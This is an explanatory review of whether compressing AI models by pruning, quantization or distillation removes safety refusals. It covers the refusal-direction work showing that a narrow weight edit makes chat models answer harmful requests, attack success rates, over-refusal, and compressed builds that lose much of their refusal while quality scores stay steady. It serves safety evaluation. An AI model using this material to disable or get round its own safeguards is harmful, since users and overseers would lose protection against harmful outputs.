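# Whether pruning, quantization and distillation remove safety-relevant structure from AI models

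## What compression does to a model, and what counts as losing a safeguard

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller, so that it fits on a phone, a laptop or a cheap server. The three main methods are pruning, which sets some of the model's numbers to zero or removes whole parts; quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. All three are meant to preserve general performance, meaning fluent text and right answers on standard tests. Developers also train safeguards into chat models, mainly the refusal of harmful requests. Compression might damage those safeguards without lowering scores on the standard tests.

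Often one party tests a model and another compresses it. Typically a developer trains a language model, tests it at full precision and publishes it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Somebody else then downloads it, converts it into a smaller file and uploads that file, which many people run. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party, and that people usually check only their capability. Making a 4-bit copy takes little effort. The instructions Debian distributes with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, show one command for converting the file and one for quantizing it.

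In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that, in a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face, quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

Compressed copies are also hard to audit. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models, from 61 publishers, and found that none recorded the full software environment that produced its files. A developer's digital signature on the original model therefore gives no assurance about the copy. There is no standard copy to audit, either. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) found that 61 of the 100 most-downloaded models in this format came from at least two publishers each. It compared files from different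 publishers for the same model at the same nominal setting, and in 98.1% of 738 such groups no two files were identical. Many of the differences are small, a few percent of the bits, but "the 4-bit version" of a model can be any of several different files. Below, "build" means one particular compressed copy, made by one method at one setting.

### Weights, activations and layers

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each piece of text.

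The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses its own weights to compute an update from the list and from information about earlier tokens, then adds that update to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. They can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and so can speak of directions in that space.

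Pruning and the kinds of quantization at issue here change the weights. The activations then change as a consequence, and so may the reply.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning is broadly either unstructured, which zeroes individual weights scattered through the model, or structured, which removes whole neurons, layers or experts (the separate sub-networks among which some models divide their work). Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero, and 50% is a common test setting. In *UNICOMP*, a comparison of all three compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) note that structured pruning in a single step makes the model run faster but reduces performance considerably, which is why unstructured pruning has become more common.

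Quantization removes nothing outright and rounds everything it touches. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the simplest 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp. The program divides the weights into blocks of 32. For each block it stores one scale $s$, and for each weight a whole number $q$ between −8 and 7, which gives sixteen possible values. When the model runs, the program restores each weight as

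$$\hat{w} = s \times q.$$

If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as the code 3 and restored as 0.03, an error of 0.0037. Every weight in the block gets a rounding error like this, normally no larger than half a step, and removing a bit roughly doubles the step. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that the program converts the weights back before computing with them. The error therefore comes from the rounded weights, not from less precise arithmetic.

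Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits each they take 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Real files are somewhat larger because they also store the scales and keep some parts at higher precision. Kurt's 16-bit copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B took 14.96 GiB, and a popular 4-bit format cut that by 69.4% instead of the expected 75%, leaving just under 5 bits per weight.

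Distillation differs from pruning and quantization because it involves a full round of training. A smaller model, the student, learns to match the teacher's outputs or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so much current work, as von Rad and colleagues describe, prunes the original model first and then trains the pruned version with the original as its teacher. A student made this way can lose a safeguard during pruning, fail to relearn it during training, or both.

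A few names recur in the literature, some for number formats, some for rounding methods and some for files:

- bf16 is a 16-bit number format in which developers commonly release their models, and it usually serves as the uncompressed reference.
- 8-bit builds allow 256 values per weight and, with their scales, take about 8.5 bits per weight.
- 4-bit builds allow sixteen values per weight and typically take between 4.25 and 5 bits once the scales are in.
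- GPTQ is a method that uses calibration data, a small sample of text, to choose the rounded values so that each layer's output changes little.
- AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, also uses calibration data, in its case to find the weights that matter most and protect them from rounding error.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and holds the weights together with the information needed to run them.
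- Q4_K_M is a popular GGUF setting that, as *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) puts it, stores most parts of the model at 4 bits and some key parts at 6.

The same label can cover different procedures. Publishers of GGUF files may or may not use calibration data, and those who do can pick any sample of text. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) points out that developers can also train a model with a given low-bit format in mind and release the result, so the developer may have tested the small copy. The worry about unnoticed loss applies mainly to copies that someone makes after testing.

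### Refusal and the refusal direction

After its initial training on very large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. They may show it example requests with the replies they want, or collect judgements about which of two replies is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. The resulting chat model will explain the benefits of yoga but decline to write a defamatory article, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

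Most work on what happens to refusal inside a compressed model starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer, at the token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and position they took the average activation over the harmful instructions and subtracted the average over the harmless ones:

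$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This gives many candidate directions. They tested these on separate sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on while changing little else.

Two interventions tested whether the chosen direction matters. Write $\hat{r}$ for $r$ scaled to length one, and $x$ for an activation. Removing the direction means subtracting from every activation whatever part of it lies along $\hat{r}$:

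$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x).$$

Adding the direction means replacing $x$ with $x + r$ at one layer. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, removing the direction led the models to answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous.

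Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer could write anything along $\hat{r}$. The edit needs no further training, and it left the models' other abilities almost intact. This result is a good part of why compression looks risky. If so narrow a change can disable refusal with little effect on other abilities, a compression method designed only to preserve general performance could in principle do similar damage without it showing in the scores. But Arditi and colleagues designed their edit to disable refusal, which rounding is not designed to do, so whether rounding ever has the same effect has to be tested.

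Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining a question that lacks necessary information, and found that many of them differed substantially. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. The single direction is therefore still useful for controlling refusal, but it doesn't capture everything that refusal depends on, so a compressed model could keep that direction and still lose part of what supports refusal.

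### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers usually measure safeguard failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but researchers also use it for harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak.

There are two common ways to count compliance. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, search each reply for typical refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if there are none. This takes little compute, but it would also count gibberish, which a badly compressed model can produce, as compliance. Kaya instead has a second language model read the whole reply and judge whether it does what the request asked. This measures compliance more directly,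 but the result depends on the judge.

The attack success rate also depends heavily on how the model is prompted. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited copy of Llama-2 7B with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. Comparing a build's rate with its original's therefore only makes sense if both models get the same requests, presented in the same way.

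A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and would be useless, so a second measure is necessary. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Joad and colleagues define the over-refusal rate as the number of harmless requests a model refuses divided by the number it receives. A standard test is XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests. Kaya adds 210 harmless requests that imitate the style of jailbreaks. If a build complies with fewer harmful requests and also refuses more harmless ones, it has not become better at telling them apart. (The term has a second use. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, applies it to any build whose quality drops by at least 5 percentage points while its refusals rise by at least 5, which is a different thing.)

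### What "removed" can mean

People who say that compression removes a safeguard may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each looks different.

Losing a safeguard may mean a change in behaviour, where the compressed model complies with requests that the original refused. This change is what matters to users. Researchers can measure it without examining the model's internals, but the measurement doesn't show what caused it.

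People who say a compressed model has lost a safeguard may mean that the internal structure is gone. In that case, the weights no longer produce a refusal direction, and repeating Arditi and colleagues' procedure on the compressed model finds no direction that switches refusal off and on. There are also intermediate cases. Chhabra and Khalili find that a pruned model can still have such a direction, but at a different layer or token position.

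Or they may mean that the structure is present but no longer controls the output. This is possible because recognising harm and refusing are separate steps inside a model. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but complied anyway. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular. In a compressed model, rounding error might likewise leave the representation of harm intact but weaken its effect on the reply. Kadadekar's measurements support this concern, because the refusal direction stayed almost parallel to the original in every quantized build examined,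 including builds that refused far less.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which concerns harmful requests in encoded form and not compression, argues that the two failures need opposite remedies. If the representation has degraded, the model needs more or better safety training, but if the model only fails to use it, repairing the link may be enough. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases. Conversely, a compressed model might lose part of the structure and still refuse every plain request, because what remains is sufficient until somebody tries a jailbreak.

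### Three views

Kadadekar argues for the first view, that compression often removes safeguards unnoticed because the people who make and approve builds check quality and assume that if it is stable, safety is too. Kaya's experiments support the second view, that compression can make a model refuse either more or less than the original, and that the number of bits does not predict which. The third view is that the loss is avoidable, because a compression method that uses harmful requests and safe replies to help choose what to keep can preserve the safeguards along with everything else.

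## How each method decides what to keep

The surest way to test whether a model needs a particular weight is to set it to zero, run the model over a large body of text and measure how much worse it does. For a model with seven billion weights, that takes seven billion runs and would still miss weights that matter only in combination. Compression methods instead use approximations that take less compute. Most of them work through the model one layer at a time and are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original on a small sample of text.

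### Pruning single weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest rule, ranks weights by absolute size, $|w|$, and zeroes the smallest, without running any text through the model. It works well on small networks and badly on large language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, using a neuron with two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If $w_1$ is the smaller weight, magnitude pruning removes it. But if $x_1$ is usually far larger than $x_2$, then $w_1x_1$ makes up most of the output, and removing $w_2$ would change the output less. Inputs often differ this much in large language models, where a few activation dimensions are about 100 times larger than the rest.

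Their own method, Wanda (short for "weights and activations"), multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$. To get $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$, the program squares the activation of input $j$ on every token in the calibration data, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The formula follows from trying to change the layer's output as little as possible. Zeroing a set $P$ of weights in row $i$ changes that output, on token $t$, by the sum of $W_{ij}x_{jt}$ over the removed weights. Squaring the change and adding it up over all tokens gives

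$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{j \in P} W_{ij}x_{jt}\Big)^2 \approx \sum_{j \in P} W_{ij}^2 \sum_t x_{jt}^2 = \sum_{j \in P} S_{ij}^2 .$$

If we approximate the inputs as uncorrelated, removing the weights with the lowest scores does the least damage. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar derivation. Sun and colleagues reach the same score by simplifying SparseGPT, an earlier method that accounts for the correlations and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

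Somebody picks a sparsity, say 50%. The program runs the calibration data into the first layer, scores its weights and zeroes the lower-scoring half of each row. Because weights are compared only within a row, every output neuron loses the same share of its incoming weights. The program then passes the data through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next one. Sun and colleagues found that at 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, but only to 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. On the 65-billion-weight version, Wanda lowered average accuracy only from 67.0% to 66.7%.

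Wanda's objective is to keep each layer's output roughly the same, but as Elluru and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the computation running through all the layers stays the same.

SNIP aims at the end result instead. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, designed it for pruning image classifiers before training, and it estimates how much the model's final loss would change without a given weight. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on examples with known targets. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, write the rule out for language models. They take a prompt and a target reply, and define the loss as $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is high when the model finds the reply unlikely. The score is

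$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|,$$

averaged over the calibration examples. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, and setting the weight to zero means moving it by a distance $w$, so slope times distance estimates the change in loss. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for all the weights at once, which is what makes the method affordable. It is a straight-line estimate, and it can be well off if the loss curves between $w$ and zero.

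### Two weights in one row

Suppose Wanda scores two weights in the same row on 1,000 tokens of text. Weight A is 0.1, and its input activation is 1 on every token. Weight B is 0.5, and its input activation is 4 on two tokens and 0 on the rest.

$$S_A = 0.1 \times \sqrt{1000 \times 1^2} = 3.16 \qquad S_B = 0.5 \times \sqrt{2 \times 4^2} = 2.83$$

Wanda prunes B first. Yet when B's input is active, B contributes 2.0 to the output, against A's 0.1. By the rule's own measure the choice is correct, since removing A adds 10 to the total squared error and removing B adds only 8. But the error from losing A comes in tiny amounts on every token, and the error from losing B falls entirely on two tokens, where it is twenty times as large. (Magnitude pruning, for all its faults, would have kept B.)

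If 50 of the tokens activate B's input instead of two, B scores 14.1 and Wanda keeps it. Three such tokens would be enough, with a score of 3.46. So if B's input responded mainly to harmful requests, whether Wanda kept B would depend on how many harmful requests the calibration data happened to contain.

This shows that scores of this kind could miss the weights that safety depends on, but not how often they do. In a real model, refusal may depend largely on weights that ordinary text also uses heavily, and Wanda would then keep those weights anyway. Experiments on real models are needed to find out which happens in practice.

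### Removing whole experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of the experts in a layer, but all the experts have to be held in memory, which makes them an obvious target for pruning. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading method, which tries the possible subsets of experts and keeps the one whose combined output on general text is closest to the full layer's. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer, so keeping six means comparing 28 subsets. Qwen1.5-MoE, which the paper also tests, has 60, far too many to compare every subset, so the program removes one expert at a time, always choosing the one whose removal does the least damage. Another rule, which needs less computation, keeps the experts that the model uses most often.

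Hu and colleagues argue that using general text to choose which experts to keep favours generalists, which contribute moderately to everything, over specialists, which matter a great deal to a few kinds of input. They instead calibrate on text from several domains, group experts by how well they perform in each domain, and keep the expert in each group whose activity is most concentrated on particular tokens. With half of Mixtral's experts removed, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 75.5% to 69.0% with their method, 62.4% with the subset search and 54.3% with the frequency rule. Removing experts at random gave 55.4%, slightly better than the frequency rule. Their method has no safety criterion, so it would protect a specialist in harmful requests only if the calibration text activated that specialist.

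### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight, so the choice is where the rounding error goes. Round-to-nearest, which llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit scheme applies block by block, doesn't try to control this and, like magnitude pruning, uses no calibration text.

GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues introduced in *GPTQ* (2022), looks for the rounded weights $\widehat{W}$ that change a layer's output least on calibration inputs $X$:

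$$\min_{\widehat{W}} \lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert_2^2 .$$

It rounds the weights in a row one after another, and after each one it shifts the weights it has not yet rounded, to cancel as much of the new error as it can. If the program has just rounded weight $w_q$, the shift to the remaining weights is

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \text{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}} \cdot (H^{-1})_{:,q}, \qquad H = 2XX^\top .$$

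The matrix $H$ records how strongly the inputs vary together on the calibration data. Suppose two inputs nearly always have the same activation. If rounding takes the first weight from 0.0337 to 0.03, GPTQ adds about 0.0037 to the second weight before rounding it, so the sum of the two contributions barely changes. Frantar and colleagues compared GPTQ with round-to-nearest on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-weight model, using perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 8.34 before compression. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54 and GPTQ to 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest made the model unusable, with a perplexity in the thousands, while GPTQ gave 8.68.

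The correction works only when the two inputs rise and fall together. On text where they don't, the added 0.0037 is another error. If the inputs move together on web pages but not on harmful requests, GPTQ could damage the model's behavior on harmful requests slightly more than its calibration error would suggest. This effect would be unintended, and whether it is large enough to matter also needs to be measured.

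AWQ is based on the observation that a small fraction of a model's weights matters far more than the rest. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then left 1% of the channels unrounded, where a channel is all the weights in a layer that multiply the same input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest average activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights, which was hardly better than choosing at random.

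Storing some channels at 16 bits and others at 3 is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important ones by scaling. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor $s$ greater than 1 before rounding and divides the matching input by $s$ when the model runs. With a rounding step of 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 normally rounds to 0.03. Doubling it first gives 0.0674, which rounds to 0.07, and halving that gives 0.035, so the error drops from 0.0037 to 0.0013. AWQ sets each channel's factor to its average activation raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, tries about 20 values of $\alpha$, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

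Because AWQ uses the average activation, it favors frequently used inputs even more than Wanda does. In the two-weight example, A's input averages 1 and B's averages 0.008, a ratio of 125, whereas Wanda's norms for the same inputs differ by a factor of less than six. AWQ would therefore protect A's channel.

AWQ depends less than GPTQ on the choice of calibration text because it takes so little information from that text. Lin and colleagues calibrated OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or office emails and tested it on both. Calibrating on one kind of text and testing on the other raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ.

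Newer methods refine the same idea, improving the copy by reducing the error that remains after calibration. *GPTAQ* (2025) compares each layer's output with the uncompressed model's output at that layer, so that drift from earlier layers doesn't build up. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) surveys other methods, which match the output of several layers together or estimate how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

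### Distillation

A distilled student has its own weights, so there is no importance score. The training objective determines what it takes over from the teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give the standard form. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the student with probabilities $p_S$ minimises its average divergence from the teacher's probabilities $p_T$:

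$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$ is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the training set, so the loss does not constrain behaviour that the set never exercises. If no prompt calls for a refusal, a student that refuses nothing can have a perfect score. Even if the set includes a few harmful prompts, they have little effect on the average. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the teacher begins its 50-token refusal with 98% probability but the student with only 50%. If the two agree on the rest of the refusal, the difference adds about 0.000001 to the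 average loss. A student with spare capacity may learn to refuse anyway, but one that is too small to match the teacher everywhere would lower its loss by almost nothing by getting this right.

Variants of distillation change the replies, but the prompts still come from a set that somebody chose. In sequence-level distillation, the student trains on text generated by the teacher. In the on-policy version that Agarwal and colleagues propose, the student generates its own replies and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. This corrects mistakes the student makes in its own replies, which a fixed set of replies may not contain.

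A distilled student can learn to recognise things that its training examples leave out. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, but left every 3 out of the training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because one parameter, its bias towards answering "3", was far too low. After the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It could recognise them because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about threes, such as which 2s look a bit like a 3.

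That result is only partly encouraging, because Hinton and colleagues knew what was missing and chose the correction that gave the best test results. Without that correction, the student's answers didn't fully reflect what it had learned about threes. A student distilled from a chat model might similarly inherit much of what it needs to recognise a harmful request but still answer too readily.

### What "label-free" covers

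A label-free score uses only a model's weights and ordinary text, with no labels marking which behaviour is safe. Magnitude qualifies because it depends on the weights alone. Wanda, SparseGPT and the usual ways of choosing experts also qualify when run on general text. GPTQ and AWQ are also label-free, but they adjust or scale weights instead of ranking them for removal.

Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, prune image classifiers by temporarily switching off one part at a time and measuring the change in loss. Their method needs a label giving the correct class of every image, such as "flower", but these labels contain no information about safety.

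SNIP is a borderline case because it needs a target reply. When the examples are ordinary questions and answers, the score reflects how much each weight helps with those answers and doesn't identify safe behaviour. The same formula measures how much each weight matters to refusing if the prompts are harmful requests and the targets are refusals. Whether a SNIP score is label-free depends on the examples, and the same is true of Wanda, which Wei and colleagues also compute on harmful requests with refusals. Safety-aware selection builds on scores of this kind.

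What none of these rules contains is a term for how bad an error would be. The layer-by-layer methods all add up squared changes in output over tokens. One could write a version that gave each token $t$ its own cost $c_t$:

$$\sum_t c_t \, \lVert (W - \widehat{W})\,x_t \rVert^2 .$$

Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ in effect set $c_t = 1$ for every token, so an output change of a given size counts the same whether it swaps one synonym for another or turns a refusal into compliance. SNIP and distillation use probabilities instead, but they also give no more weight to a fall in the probability of "sorry" at the start of a refusal than to an equal fall for any other word. Magnitude pruning and round-to-nearest don't account for the consequences of an error at all.

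Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on standard accuracy measures. In their 2022 ethics statement, they called for a thorough study of how compression affects "secondary measures", particularly bias.

### The choice of calibration text

Because every token counts equally, the only way to give a behaviour more weight is to put more examples of it in the calibration data. The default calibration sets are small and drawn from general text. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in total, from C4, a large collection of crawled web pages. Sun and colleagues used the same amount of C4 for Wanda, and Lin and colleagues used a small sample from the Pile, another general text collection. *Towards Green AI* (2026) still gives 128 random samples as a typical setting for GPTQ. Random web pages will seldom contain a harmful request to an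 assistant followed by a refusal.

C4 became the default calibration text for pruning without much testing. In *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) used Wanda to prune Llama 2-Chat 7B to 50% sparsity. Average accuracy over nine tasks was 45.4% before pruning, 36.6% after pruning with C4, and 38.2% after pruning with the Pile. The small difference between C4 and the Pile suggests that the choice of text hardly matters, and an earlier comparison by Williams and Aletras reached much the same conclusion.

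Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, show that average accuracy misses most of the effect of calibration text. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, using different calibration texts. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points across four choices of text. But the model kept just 0.4% of its original coding ability when calibrated on 128 sequences from C4, compared with 52.3% when calibrated on 128 sequences from an equal mix of general, commonsense, code and mathematics text.

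Gains in one ability can also offset losses in another when scores are averaged. With Wanda, four single-source texts gave overall scores within one point of each other, while the scores for general ability and for code each varied by about seven. The effect of the text depends on the method and on how much it compresses the model. With SparseGPT, the mixed text gave an overall score 4.6 points higher than C4 at 30% sparsity and 18.8 points higher at 60%. With Wanda at 60%, its advantage was under four points.

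These experiments concern pruning, mostly at sparsities where the model has already lost much of its ability, so they don't carry over directly to a 4-bit quantized model. They do show that two abilities can respond very differently to the same calibration text. Commonsense retention under SparseGPT stayed between about 82% and 86% whatever text was used, even text with no commonsense questions, while coding ability nearly vanished unless the sample contained code or something close to it. Xu and colleagues didn't test refusals, which might behave like either ability.

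## The case that compression removes safeguards unnoticed

People who think compression removes safeguards unnoticed make two claims. The modest one is that good quality scores never justify skipping a safety test, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish it. The bolder one is that compression often damages refusal while quality scores hold steady. This claim depends on how many compressed models are affected and how badly, and the evidence for it is weaker.

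### Early studies

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was the first thorough study of the question. It applied five compression techniques to three leading language models and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. A 4-bit copy stayed as trustworthy as its original, and moderate quantization even improved some scores, such as those for ethics and fairness. Pruning to 50% sparsity and quantizing to 3 bits both did substantial damage, and Hong and colleagues warned that tests of ordinary performance would not reveal it. At the time, these results suggested that 4-bit copies were safe and that the danger lay in more aggressive compression.

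Later work was less reassuring about 4-bit quantization. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique it tested reduced safety, and that techniques applied after training, the usual kind, reduced it most. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the damage depends on the combination of method and model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 questions that GPT-4o rated more likely than not to draw a refusal, and had another language model judge whether each reply was safe.

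Of three 4-bit quantization methods, the one that kept Llama safest was the least safe on Mistral. The original Llama gave safe replies 93.1% of the time, compared with 93.3% under QUIK (which leaves the most important weights unrounded), 89.5% under AWQ and 84.4% under QuIP# (which rounds weights in groups). The original Mistral gave safe replies 84.8% of the time, and this fell to 83.1% under AWQ, 79.5% under QuIP# and 76.4% under QUIK.

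Kharinaev and colleagues also show that a safety test can miss the loss of a safeguard. They tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed by Arditi and colleagues' method. Human assessors rated 37.0% of its replies unsafe, against 7.4% for the original, yet both models scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. A model can evidently pick the safe answer on such a test and still comply with a harmful request. Three of the six earlier studies they review used only multiple-choice questions, so those three could have missed a loss of refusal.

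### Kadadekar's test of quality scores

Kadadekar tested whether someone who approved builds on quality alone would approve unsafe ones. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. Six are baselines, either the 16-bit original or the most precise copy available, and the other 45 are compressed builds. The study uses six models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion weights each. The formats are GGUF at several levels of precision and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

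Every build answered the same 735 quality prompts, which included summaries, questions and coding tasks. Kadadekar scored the replies on coherence and on similarity to a reference text, using BERTScore to compare meaning and ROUGE-L to compare word sequences. A separate set of 468 prompts tested refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

A build counts as a hidden-danger case if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points, or rises, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. If quality falls by between 2 and 5 points, Kadadekar calls it a near-hidden-danger case. The "direct refusal" count comes from phrase matching, and the "judge refusal" count comes from a language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table below uses direct refusal and shows seven of the ten cases. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are GGUF settings, nominally 3-bit and 2-bit.

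| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in direct refusal (points) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | hidden-danger |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | hidden-danger |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | hidden-danger |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | hidden-danger |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | hidden-danger |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | hidden-danger |
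| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 | near-hidden-danger |

There are nine hidden-danger cases, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 percentage points, and one near case. In all ten, the change in direct refusal is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that the refusal test had 220 prompts. If so, the hidden-danger losses range from 27 to 150 refusals.

The hidden-danger cases are concentrated in two formats, AWQ and GPTQ, where they make up seven of the 11 builds. In two more, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality collapsed along with safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. That leaves the two builds of Qwen2.5-7B as the only AWQ or GPTQ builds that Kadadekar did not reject.

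Only two of the 34 compressed GGUF builds are hidden-danger cases, and one is the near case, all at Q3_K_S or Q2_K. None of the six builds at Q4_K_M, the popular 4-bit setting, is a hidden-danger case, though one failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. Judge refusal at that setting never changed by more than 2.73 points. This matters for the bold claim because Q4_K_M is much closer to what people run on laptops than a GPTQ build is. The 4-bit builds in Kadadekar's study include some of the worst and some that barely changed.

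Kadadekar's other argument is that the relationship between quality and safety across a model's builds differs from model to model. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs, and calculated each pair's correlation separately for every model. For all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. BERTScore and refusal, for instance, moved together in three models and in opposite directions in the other three. Pooling the models into one average would hide these differences.

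Chance alone could explain why all 36 pairings split. If the sign of each correlation were a coin toss, six models would all agree only once in 32 tries, so we would expect about 35 of the 36 pairings to split. The result fits the idea that quality scores don't reliably indicate safety, which is enough for the modest claim, but it isn't good evidence that the relationship truly reverses from one model family to another.

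### How well the nine cases hold up

The two most extreme cases are the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 62 and 68 points of direct refusal while their BERTScore rose by more than 8 points. Kadadekar's rule treats any rise as acceptable, and a team that worries only about falling quality would presumably approve these builds. But a rise that large shows that the builds now write quite differently from the original, and a team checking for changes in either direction would have had a reason to investigate.

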